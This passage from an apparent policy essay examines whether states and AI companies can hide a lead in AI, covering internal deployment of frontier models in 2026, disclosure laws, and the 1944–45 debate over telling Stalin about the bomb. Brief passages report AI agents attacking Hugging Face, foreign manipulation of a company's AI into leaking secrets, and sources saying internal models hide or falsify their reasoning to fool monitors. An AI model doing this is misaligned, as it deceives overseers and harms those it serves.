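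Barnett and Scher also explain why visibility matters more as progress speeds up. They define a state's breakout time as the time it needs to move secretly beyond agreed limits. Deterrence works only if a rival can notice and respond within that time. Large training runs need thousands of chips and are fairly easy to see, but a state that only needed to train an existing model a little further might break out before anyone noticed. Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening the breakout time by dismantling data centres or deleting the most capable models, though rivals would then need some way to confirm that no copies remained.

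### Whether secrecy will become easier

Better algorithms would let a leader pull ahead while satellite pictures of its data centres stayed the same. They also reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so a hidden site could eventually do what only a huge one can today. But developers can use the same algorithms in the huge sites. The largest site that a state could plausibly hide would have about a twelfth of the chips in Colossus 2, so it would match Colossus 2 only if its algorithms were about twelve times as efficient. A leader relying on that advantage would have to protect its algorithms more than the building, and algorithms are more vulnerable to spies.

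If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would know about it and be able to leak it. AI Prospects expects automated research to make sudden advances more likely and the direction of progress harder to predict, so rivals would struggle to forecast even the work they knew about. But AI systems can also give secrets away. *I'm Sorry Dave* warns that a foreign state might get a company's own AI to pass on sensitive information. AI agents can also reveal their abilities without any foreign help, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

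Developers might also spread their computing over many ordinary-looking sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect techniques for training models across distant computers to make detection harder. For now, though, the industry is building larger sites. According to Epoch, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity every seven.

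The pressures against secrecy are stronger now. Commercial staff can leave and talk, investors want news, and laboratories are poorly protected against foreign governments. A government could reduce all three by moving the work into a closed project, but Harris and Harris estimate that many of the necessary security measures would take months or years. Rivals would have time to notice the construction and to see that well-known researchers had disappeared from public life. Strict security might still fail, as it did when Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

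### What a leader could expect to keep secret

American companies already advertise their AI projects, so the United States could hide only the existence of a separate government project. It might hide this for some months by running the project inside a data centre that a company already uses. If the project needed its own site on the largest scale, people would probably notice the construction, although the government could lie about the site's purpose.

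A large site's location is the hardest fact to hide and the first that outsiders learn. A rival may still not know which of the many large sites trains the best models. That uncertainty could make an attack harder, but it could also lead the rival to hit more sites if it did attack.

Capability is easier to conceal, at least for a few months. DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington even though the company was not hiding from inspectors and soon published the model. American companies have kept stronger models internal, but employees have talked about them, and OpenAI's agents accidentally exposed some of their abilities. A rival could therefore learn that the leader had something much better than its public products without knowing how much better. It would have to plan for a range of possibilities, and a frightened government might plan for the worst.

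The method is safe from satellites and fairly safe from the public, but not from a foreign intelligence service while laboratories remain as poorly protected as Harris and Harris describe. If they are even roughly right, a leading state should assume that its main rival can obtain most important techniques within months, and should not rely on secrecy to preserve its lead.

The easiest thing for a leading state to hide about its AI programme is what it intends to do with it. A spy might steal a plan, but the government may not have made one, and the next president could discard it. This does little to help a state with peaceful aims, because Chinese leaders will have to guess what its data centres are for.

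## Frontier models kept inside companies

A company can hide part of a national lead in AI by using a model internally before selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment. Engineers might have the new model write software or design experiments for its successor. The company may later release the model, release a weaker version or keep it to itself. Meanwhile, Chinese analysts who test American products are measuring an older model, so they underrate the American lead even if the US government has not decided to hide anything.

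### Why companies use models before releasing them

Stix and most of her co-authors work at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In April 2025 they predicted that companies would use their most advanced future systems internally before anyone else could. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, skilled researchers are an AI company's most valuable and scarcest resource, and a model that does some of their work speeds up everything else. Internal use also shields the work from competitors and outside oversight, and Apollo Research warns that the best systems may eventually exist only inside companies.

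Companies also have more ordinary reasons to keep a model internal. Safety tests take time, and a new model may cost too much to run for millions of customers. It may also be too dangerous to sell, as Anthropic judged when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. Keeping a model internal also prevents competitors from distilling it.

If internal models speed up research, the hidden part of the lead can be larger than the release delay suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that a company keeps each new model to itself for three months and that its researchers work twice as fast with it. By the time the public gets the model, the company has made as much progress as it would have made in six months without it. A Chinese analyst who allowed for the three-month delay would still miss half of the gap.

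### The gap in 2026

The broadest claim about the gap comes from Mills, whose unnamed sources said on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources gave no test scores or dates from which to estimate the gap in months. Many had also taken sides in the dispute they were describing, and worried employees had more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem of controlling these models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. The companies have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

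Still, in the replies that Mills printed, neither company denied having much stronger models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model for more security work. The sources did not claim that the models surpass people in virtually every field. Both companies had already published mathematics from unreleased models, so outsiders had something to check.

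OpenAI released the larger collection on 6 October. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes new results from an internal OpenAI frontier model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. Constantin (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results in *OpenAI maths release*, and reports that the same model had produced OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

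The manuscripts are not yet established results, however. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), whose title gives the reduced count. About 42% of the main results had versions that a computer could check, but even these could turn out to be already known or unimportant. The collection is still strong evidence that OpenAI had a model well beyond its public ones in mathematics, because many new results would remain even if a few hundred were wrong.

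The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a single result, but outsiders have checked it much more thoroughly. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

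The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the Lean language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Members compiled the files dozens of times. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, not a similar but easier one. Several checking programs, some from third parties, then accepted the proof.

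Mathematicians do not yet understand why the proof works. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that a computer is far pickier than he is, but that he still had to do the work himself (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a complete account that people could read by early December. Alpöge also claims a proof of a broader version of the hypothesis, which the certificate does not cover.

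It is less clear how much the proof shows about Claude's abilities. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Alpöge had not named the version he used, though later reports, including Mills's, call it an unreleased research version. Alpöge is a specialist who had been preparing for the problem since his student days. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes him as saying that he steered the work to the right setting and that Claude then supplied the decisive step. The result therefore shows what a strong model can do with an unusually well-prepared person. OpenAI's single-prompt papers are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

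### The gap in months

The dates of some of these announcements give a rough idea of how long companies keep models to themselves. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared on 1 August and credited ten results to an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported Astra's release in early September. Preparing the manuscripts took time, so OpenAI must have been using the model on the problems before August.

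| Model | First public evidence of its ability | What happened next | Time inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | Ten results, 1 August | Release in early September | At least one month |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | Proof, September | Still unreleased on 24 November | At least two months |
| Anthropic's research version of Claude | First step towards the Riemann proof, 6 October | Still unreleased on 24 November | At least seven weeks |

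The last row assumes that Alpöge used the research version from the start. The date of the first step comes from a timeline that he says Claude compiled. Anthropic announced in August that an unreleased Claude had raised the share of the function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. If that was the same model, the company had kept it unreleased for at least three months by late November.

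All of these are minimum times, because a company can use a model long before it announces anything. In May, OpenAI published a result from another unreleased model. OpenAI did not say whether that model was an early Astra, but if it was, the company had it for about four months before releasing it. In September, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This suggests a model can outperform the best public models before its developers have finished it.

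By a reasonable estimate, the leading American companies in late 2026 have internal models at least one to three months ahead of what they sell. Released Chinese models are about half a year behind released American ones. The real gap is that figure plus the time American companies hold their models before release, minus the time Chinese companies hold theirs. If the Americans hold models for three months and the Chinese for one, the real gap is about eight months. If both hold them equally long, the public figure is correct. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they hold models, so American officials can't be sure that internal models add to the lead.

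Results in mathematics may also exaggerate the gap. Developers can train a model on proofs because a computer can check whether each one is right, and few other kinds of work can be checked so clearly. A model that is a year ahead in mathematics might be only two months ahead in planning a military operation.

### Announcing a withheld model and hiding one

Beijing may not know that a hidden model exists. If a company announces a model but doesn't release it, Beijing knows roughly what the model can do but can't test it. OpenAI has often done this. In February it published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, and between May and October it announced results from unreleased models several more times.

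A rival can learn much from such announcements. OpenAI's collection contains roughly one family of results for every 11 problems attempted, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Finding the ten solutions in August would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's normal prices. Chinese researchers can therefore estimate how widely and how cheaply the model succeeds in mathematics. But they learn almost nothing about how OpenAI trained the model, and they can distil only the outputs that the company chose to publish.

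Rival governments also can't tell where the model's abilities end. A published success shows the least that a model can do, and a worried government may wonder what else it can do. In the attack-or-wait model, this could raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, without giving the rival any test that might lower it again. A company that also published its failures would be more reassuring. OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted, which is a step in this direction.

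Developers disclose other facts in system cards, which report a model's test results and dangers. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. A military planner in Beijing would want both facts. In September Anthropic published an index of how far its own research is automated, which put the share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a 26% share does not imply that the company works 26% faster. But the index covers the activity that supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction most want to watch, and a spy would otherwise have struggled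 to measure it.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign persons. This is the clearest case of a government withholding models without concealing them, because their names and system card were already public. The order stopped Chinese developers from distilling the models and criminals from using them. Americans also lost access, presumably because the company could not reliably tell foreign customers from domestic ones.

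A government that wanted to avoid alarming Beijing would have done better to arrange a quiet delay before the release. By June the models were already on sale, and officials had to choose between leaving them on sale and drawing attention to them.

### Who decides

A company's executives normally decide when to reveal a new model, and their reasons can have nothing to do with China. In Alpöge's account, as reported by Freedom Bunker, the Riemann proof came together late on a Sunday night, four days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. They worked out that there was "a constraint to respect", and he published on the Friday, the day after trading began. He called the timing horrible and said he was responsible for not waiting even longer. There is no public sign that any government official took part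 in the decision.

Companies can also misjudge their upcoming results. In August Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques behind its partial result to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later one of its mathematicians had a proof, although he may have used different techniques. A government that relied on the company's forecasts would also have been surprised.

Chinese officials may not believe that companies make these decisions alone. Xiao (2025) found that Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest add that a rival might believe in close links between the government and the companies even if few exist. They also note that the government may buy advanced AI from independent companies, and they cite the Defense Department's 2025 awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI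 as evidence of its interest. The June order gave Beijing further evidence that companies don't decide alone, since it showed that Washington could stop a company from serving its customers.

Accidental secrecy is dangerous because it can be mistaken for deliberate concealment. If OpenAI holds back a model for three months because its tests are unfinished, an analyst who sees the company as an arm of the state may conclude that Washington is concealing a weapon. American officials could deny it, but they might not know enough about the model to explain the delay.

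### What developers must tell governments

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report very large training runs to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal officials have since relied mainly on voluntary arrangements to learn about new models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion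 in damage in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

These duties cover a model's risks but not how advanced it is. A company could tell California that it had assessed a model and found the risk acceptable without saying how far the model surpassed the company's products. The law requires a fuller report on a new model only when the company offers the model to outsiders. The state also excludes the summaries from public records, so neither Chinese readers nor Californian voters can see them there.

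New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. If the office's staff are technically skilled, they may learn more from the same kind of filing than an emergency agency would.

The European Union's AI Act could give officials earlier warning. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or once it is clear that it will. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. Under one of its introductory clauses, some models that companies use purely for internal processes are exempt, but the most capable models should always meet the relevant obligations.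 An American company that never sold a model in Europe could argue that the rules do not apply to it. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put it on the market, but they could use the model internally for months before that report was due.

A state office in California may hold a legally required summary of the risks of an American company's internal model, while the White House has only what the company volunteers. Possibly neither knows how capable the model is. The president cannot decide whether to reveal or conceal a lead he doesn't know about. A law that gave the federal government the same information would fix this, but it would also create another set of files that spies could steal.

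### The cost at home

When a company keeps a model from China, it also keeps the model from Congress, the public and most of the researchers who might find its faults. The Riemann proof is unusual because anyone can check it without access to Claude. To check a company's claim that an internal model is safe, an outside researcher would have to test the model itself.

This matters more if the models are as hard to supervise as Mills's sources said. Researchers have traditionally watched for dangerous behaviour by reading the steps a model writes out before it answers. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide these steps or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees also fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Outsiders cannot confirm or dismiss these claims while companies keep the models internal.

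Constantin reports that in September the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked companies to stop testing private models on hard problems. It warned of a "two-tier system" in which companies get ahead of everyone else in the field. A week later OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. It followed some of the panel's other advice, such as disclosing the computing used, but argued that it should keep evaluating internal models on mathematics because this helps it develop tools for scientists.

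Stix and colleagues worry about two much larger dangers. A company might use a model with harmful goals to help build its successors, and people could gradually lose control of the research without anyone outside noticing. Or a few people in a company could gain enormous power from AI that nobody else knew existed, and escape democratic checks. In 2025, they found hardly any rules for internal deployment. They recommended that companies decide in advance which employees and systems may use a powerful model and for what, have an internal board oversee this, and share selected information with governments. They also wanted companies and governments to plan together for an emergency. California's law covers only part of these recommendations.

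Keeping every frontier model inside companies would not remove these dangers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today describes a compromise under discussion, in which outsiders would reach the most advanced systems only through limited products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. This would spread some of the benefits and make distillation harder, but it would do little for outside safety researchers, who need to study how models behave without those limits.

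For now, employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders that something is wrong. SB 53 protects some of them if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not if they go to a journalist. Those who spoke to Mills went to a journalist anyway, and Chinese officials could read the article as soon as American legislators could. If employees trusted the official channels more, a government could learn about a dangerous model without its rival finding out at the same time.

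## Whether to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb, 1944 to 1945

In 1944 the United States and Britain were building the atomic bomb and had not told the Soviet Union, a rival but also their ally against Germany. American officials argued for more than a year over whether to do so. Many participants left memoranda and diaries, and historians have since read Soviet records as well. We can therefore compare what the participants assumed about how long the lead would last, and about what Stalin knew, with what was happening in Moscow.

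### Bohr's proposal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the bomb's designers at Los Alamos, New Mexico. He wanted President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell Stalin that the project existed and invite him to discuss how to control such weapons, but not to give him the designs. He thought they had to do this before the bomb was ready, because an offer to talk from a government that already had one would look like a threat.

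According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bohr was aware that the Soviets had known about the work since 1942, and he expected them to do everything they could to catch up. If he was right, Roosevelt and Churchill would lose little by telling Stalin about the project, since he already knew of it and their lead would not last. They might gain some trust in return, which would be much harder if they waited to announce a finished weapon. According to The New York Review of Books, Bohr knew how little Soviet officials respected the truth and thought an open world would be out of character for their government, which was why he wanted to consult Moscow so early.

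Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. When Bohr asked whether he might write afterwards, Churchill replied that he would be honoured to receive a letter as long as it was not about politics. Roosevelt was much friendlier in August, and Bohr left believing that the president agreed with him. On 7 September he sent Roosevelt a letter that again urged an agreement on international control and warned against an American and British monopoly. A Soviet physics journal published the letter many years later under the heading *Physicists in Defense of Peace*.

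### The decision at Hyde Park

Later that month Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and chose secrecy. In a short aide-mémoire, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected telling the world about the bomb as a step towards an agreement on controlling it. "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. They agreed that their two countries would keep working together after Japan's defeat, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

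The aide-mémoire does not estimate how long the monopoly would last. Churchill wanted a joint monopoly because he believed it would secure the peace after the war. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* also quotes his fear of "the threat from the east" and his warning that Germany or Russia might win the race for a weapon of international blackmail. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could tell a third party about the bomb without the other's consent, so Roosevelt would have had to break a promise to Churchill to follow Bohr's advice.

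Roosevelt did not show his advisers the aide-mémoire recording what he and Churchill had agreed, and after he died American officials had to ask the British for an authenticated copy. While he was alive, the advisers had to guess at his policy from his conversation. On 22 September he called in Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, and asked whether Bohr was discreet. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded that he and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, both vouched for Bohr. Bush was one of the few people in Washington who might have taken up Bohr's proposal, but he had misunderstood it. He wrote that Bohr's ideas seemed to include British and American control of the bomb after the war, which is nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

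### Bush and Conant's warning

Bush disagreed with Roosevelt's plans for a close partnership with Britain, but he could not say so in front of Cherwell. Three days later he saw Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush describes telling Stimson that a closely held monopoly might lead the Soviet Union to make "extraordinary efforts" in secret and produce a clash in perhaps 20 years. He thought there would be much less danger of a secret race if scientists everywhere exchanged their results.

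On 30 September Bush and his colleague James Conant sent Stimson a fuller analysis. They thought the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years, and that hydrogen bombs, which would be far more powerful, might follow. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organization whose inspectors could enter every laboratory, factory and military site in the world that dealt with atomic energy. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, reports that historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg see the memorandum as an attempt to correct Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that a monopoly could last.

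Bush and Conant's case for disclosure would have held even if Stalin had no spies. The basic physics was known all over the world, and so many companies were working for the project that Americans generally knew the government was doing something in the field. They also assumed that a free country could not keep such a secret for long. Bohr wanted to speak to Stalin before the bomb worked, whereas Bush told Roosevelt that almost everything should come out when the war ended or when somebody used the bomb. Bush and Conant saw disclosure as a way to get inspections, and they did not rely on Soviet goodwill.

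Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt. Stimson doubted that he could get the president's attention for long enough. On 31 December he gave Roosevelt his own view, which he recorded in his diary. He knew that the Soviets were spying on the project but believed that they had not yet learned anything important. Excluding them troubled him, but he did not want to confide in them until the United States was sure of getting something in return.

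### The Interim Committee

Roosevelt died in April 1945. On 25 April Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, briefed President Truman on it. Stimson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, prepared for that meeting, that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not hold it alone indefinitely. Two days before the meeting, Groves had argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that peace would be more likely if the United States kept its lead. By mid-May Stimson was calling the bomb a "master card" in dealing with Moscow.

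In May Stimson set up the Interim Committee to recommend how to use the bomb and what to do about it after the war. At its meeting on 31 May the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested raising the subject with the Soviets in general terms, without details of production. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, was sure that the Soviets would not pass what they learned to the Japanese. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) reports that Marshall also suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test. The scientists would have learned that the bomb worked, and roughly how powerful it was, but not how to build one.

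James Byrnes, Truman's representative and soon his secretary of state, opposed telling the Soviets anything because he feared that even a general statement would lead Stalin to ask for a share in the partnership, as the British already had. He wanted the United States to produce as much as it could, stay ahead, and use its monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. The committee largely followed him, though it also wanted better political relations with Moscow.

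Byrnes's policy made sense only if the American monopoly lasted long enough to use. Groves thought the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard, who visited Byrnes at the end of May, recalled Byrnes saying that Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. On 1 June the committee asked executives from four companies that had built the American plants how long the Soviets would take. Their estimates ranged from about three years, if the Soviets had German help or good spies, to about ten. The longer estimates depended on secrecy as well as industrial capacity, and nobody at the meeting knew how much Moscow had already learned.

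On 6 June 1945, Stimson proposed to Truman that every country should make its atomic work public and submit to inspection, but he insisted that the United States should reveal no secrets until the inspection system was in place. The two men also agreed that a partnership with Moscow would require Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. They were now treating disclosure as something to trade for political gains that had little to do with the bomb.

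### The scientists' reply

In June, a group of University of Chicago scientists who had worked on making plutonium for the bomb sent Stimson a report. The physicist James Franck led the group, and Szilard was one of its main contributors. The scientists thought that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to catch up if the United States kept working hard. They expected an arms race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They wanted the United States to show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city, because they thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control.

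The Franck report also contains a less famous argument for hiding the bomb. It suggested that if Washington saw little hope of an agreement, the United States might do better to postpone even a demonstration. On this view, the most valuable secret was that the bomb worked, because other countries would enter the race reluctantly if they didn't know that for certain.

Oppenheimer and three other physicists on the committee's scientific panel rejected the demonstration but recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, that the work had made considerable progress and that the weapon might be ready during the war. They also wanted to invite suggestions on how the countries might cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee changed its position and recommended that Truman use the coming summit to tell Stalin that the United States was working on the bomb and expected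 to use it against Japan, and perhaps to offer talks later.

### Truman's remark at Potsdam

The first test, in New Mexico on 16 July, succeeded as the leaders gathered at Potsdam, near Berlin. Stimson, who was there, became more doubtful about Stalin. He wrote to Truman that no system of control could work if it relied on a state whose secret police denied people basic freedoms. He thought the United States should go slowly and consider how to use its monopoly to change the character of the Soviet state.

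In Washington, the rest of the Interim Committee met on 19 July to consider a new proposal by Bush and Conant for control through the United Nations. According to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945), the members put off the discussion until after Potsdam. Truman therefore had no agreed American plan to offer Stalin, even if he had wanted to.

On 24 July, at the end of a session, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusually destructive force. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Truman did not use the word "atomic" or suggest talks. The Department of Energy concludes that he did the minimum necessary to warn the Soviets that he was about to use the bomb.

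Twenty years later Byrnes gave one reason for this reticence. NZPA-Reuter's *War-time Ally Mistrusted* reports him saying on television that, once the test had succeeded, neither he nor Truman was anxious for the Soviets to enter the war against Japan. Truman's remark to Stalin fell between the secrecy that Churchill had wanted and the consultation that Bohr had wanted. Stalin learned almost nothing new from it about American capability, but he did learn that Truman, after years of alliance, was willing to tell him only this much.

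### The Smyth report

On 12 August 1945, six days after the United States bombed Hiroshima, the American government published a history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. He described the scientific principles, the ways of making uranium-235 and plutonium, and the organization of the work. He left out much of the chemistry and engineering and nearly everything about how the bomb worked. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, approved the report partly to show thousands of scientists what they could and could not discuss.

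Anyone who bought the Smyth Report could now read more about the American methods than Truman had told Stalin in person. The Soviets translated it and printed about 30,000 copies. They could use it to check their spies' reports and to see which routes had succeeded. The American editors also removed a passage about a problem in the plutonium reactors after an earlier version had already gone out. This was a mistake, because anyone who compared the two versions could see that someone thought the passage important. The Russian edition included the passage.

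The report probably saved the Soviets less time than this suggests, because they already had better information on some points. But its publication makes the previous month's secrecy look odd, because officials had hidden the project's existence from an ally for diplomatic reasons and then revealed much of the science for domestic ones. They received no goodwill or inspections in exchange for this useful information.

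### Stimson changes his mind

On 11 September, ten days before he retired, Stimson sent Truman a new memorandum. He now thought that demanding changes inside the Soviet Union as a condition of sharing would only make Moscow more suspicious, and wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him." He proposed approaching the Soviets directly, with British support, to limit the bomb as a weapon and encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States would stop work on bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he admitted that this was a risk but thought it smaller than the risk of never getting a lasting agreement.

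Unlike Byrnes, Stimson thought it mattered little whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build a bomb. He expected them to get one either way, and cared more about whether they would then be willing to cooperate. His successor, Robert Patterson, agreed. In a letter that the State Department later published, Patterson told Truman that the best-qualified experts had no doubt that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help in four to twenty years.

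Truman's cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September and split. Newspapers reported the argument almost at once, so Moscow could follow it. On 12 October, the Soviet news agency TASS prepared a secret digest of foreign news that included testimony by the Harvard astronomer Harlow Shapley. He had told senators that he thought it unwise to conceal the main facts about atomic energy for long.

Byrnes had meanwhile tried negotiating with the backing of the American atomic monopoly. At a conference in London in September, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded very little. According to the Department of Energy, Byrnes returned home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. But he was no more willing to hold talks on controlling it, and on 10 October he said he would urge Truman to delay them.

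### What Stalin knew

Soviet intelligence learned of the British plans for a bomb in the autumn of 1941. By early 1943 the physicist Igor Kurchatov was running a small Soviet project and reading stolen British and American reports. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, went to Los Alamos in 1944. By June 1945, several weeks before the first test, he had given the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also passed them secrets from Los Alamos.

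Bohr was therefore right about what Stalin knew, and Stimson was wrong. Stalin had already known for years that the project existed when the decision was made not to tell him. The secrecy did affect Congress, the American public and Truman, who learned the full story only after he became president.

Stalin knew about the American bomb project from stolen reports, but he did not act as though he understood its importance. The Soviet project, led by Igor Kurchatov, stayed small while the Americans were building whole towns for theirs. In May 1945 Kurchatov and a senior official urged Stalin to speed it up, with no visible result. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that some of the stolen reports might be a trick. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee under Beria with the power to take whatever people and materials it needed.

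This sequence supports the Franck group's point that knowing a weapon works matters more to a government than knowing that a rival is trying to build one. It also counts against a simple version of Bohr's proposal, because if Roosevelt had told Stalin in 1944 that the bomb was real and close, he would have confirmed the spies' reports, and Stalin might have started his crash programme a year earlier.

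### The forecasts

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Time's *World War III Preview* quotes a much earlier guess by the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945 and thought the Soviets might build a bomb in three years. He scoffed at Groves's estimate to a Senate committee that they would need 20 to 60.

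| Forecaster | When | Time the Soviets would need | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 |
| Groves | Spring 1945 | 20 years | 1965 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years | 1948–49 |
| Experts whom Patterson cited | September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 1949–65 |
| Langmuir | Early 1946 | 3 years | 1949 |
| Groves | To the Senate | 20 to 60 years | From about 1965 |

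The scientists' estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb were much closer than those of General Groves, who ran the project. The scientists reasoned that any strong country could repeat the physics, and would have the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built. Groves gave more weight to American industry and to uranium, which he hoped the United States and Britain could control by buying up the world's best ore. But in 1945 the Soviets found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and they soon had mines in Eastern Europe.

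The scientists were also a little lucky, because they did not know about Fuchs, whose spying shortened the Soviet effort, or that Stalin would wait until August 1945 to give it priority. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet project, estimated that spying saved one or two years. Without it, the Soviets might have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still far closer to the scientists' forecasts than to Groves's.

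Like Groves, American intelligence overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, Central Intelligence Agency analysts still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable.

### Whether telling Stalin earlier would have mattered

In *A World Destroyed* (1975), Martin Sherwin treated the rejection of Bohr's advice as a lost opportunity. He argued that Roosevelt had already chosen to keep the bomb as a diplomatic advantage over Moscow, and that Truman inherited this policy. The choice made postwar cooperation harder, although nobody can show that an early approach to Moscow would have worked. McGeorge Bundy, who helped Stimson write his memoirs and later advised President Kennedy, also regretted that nobody tried.

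Holloway, who had access to Soviet sources that Sherwin lacked, was more doubtful. He concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Roosevelt or Truman told him. Stalin saw the bomb as a symbol of power as well as a weapon, and he expected conflict with the capitalist countries in the long run. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), similarly thought that international control had little chance. They stressed how Soviet espionage affected thinking in Washington. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of a spy ring in September 1945, just as Truman was considering Stimson's memorandum.

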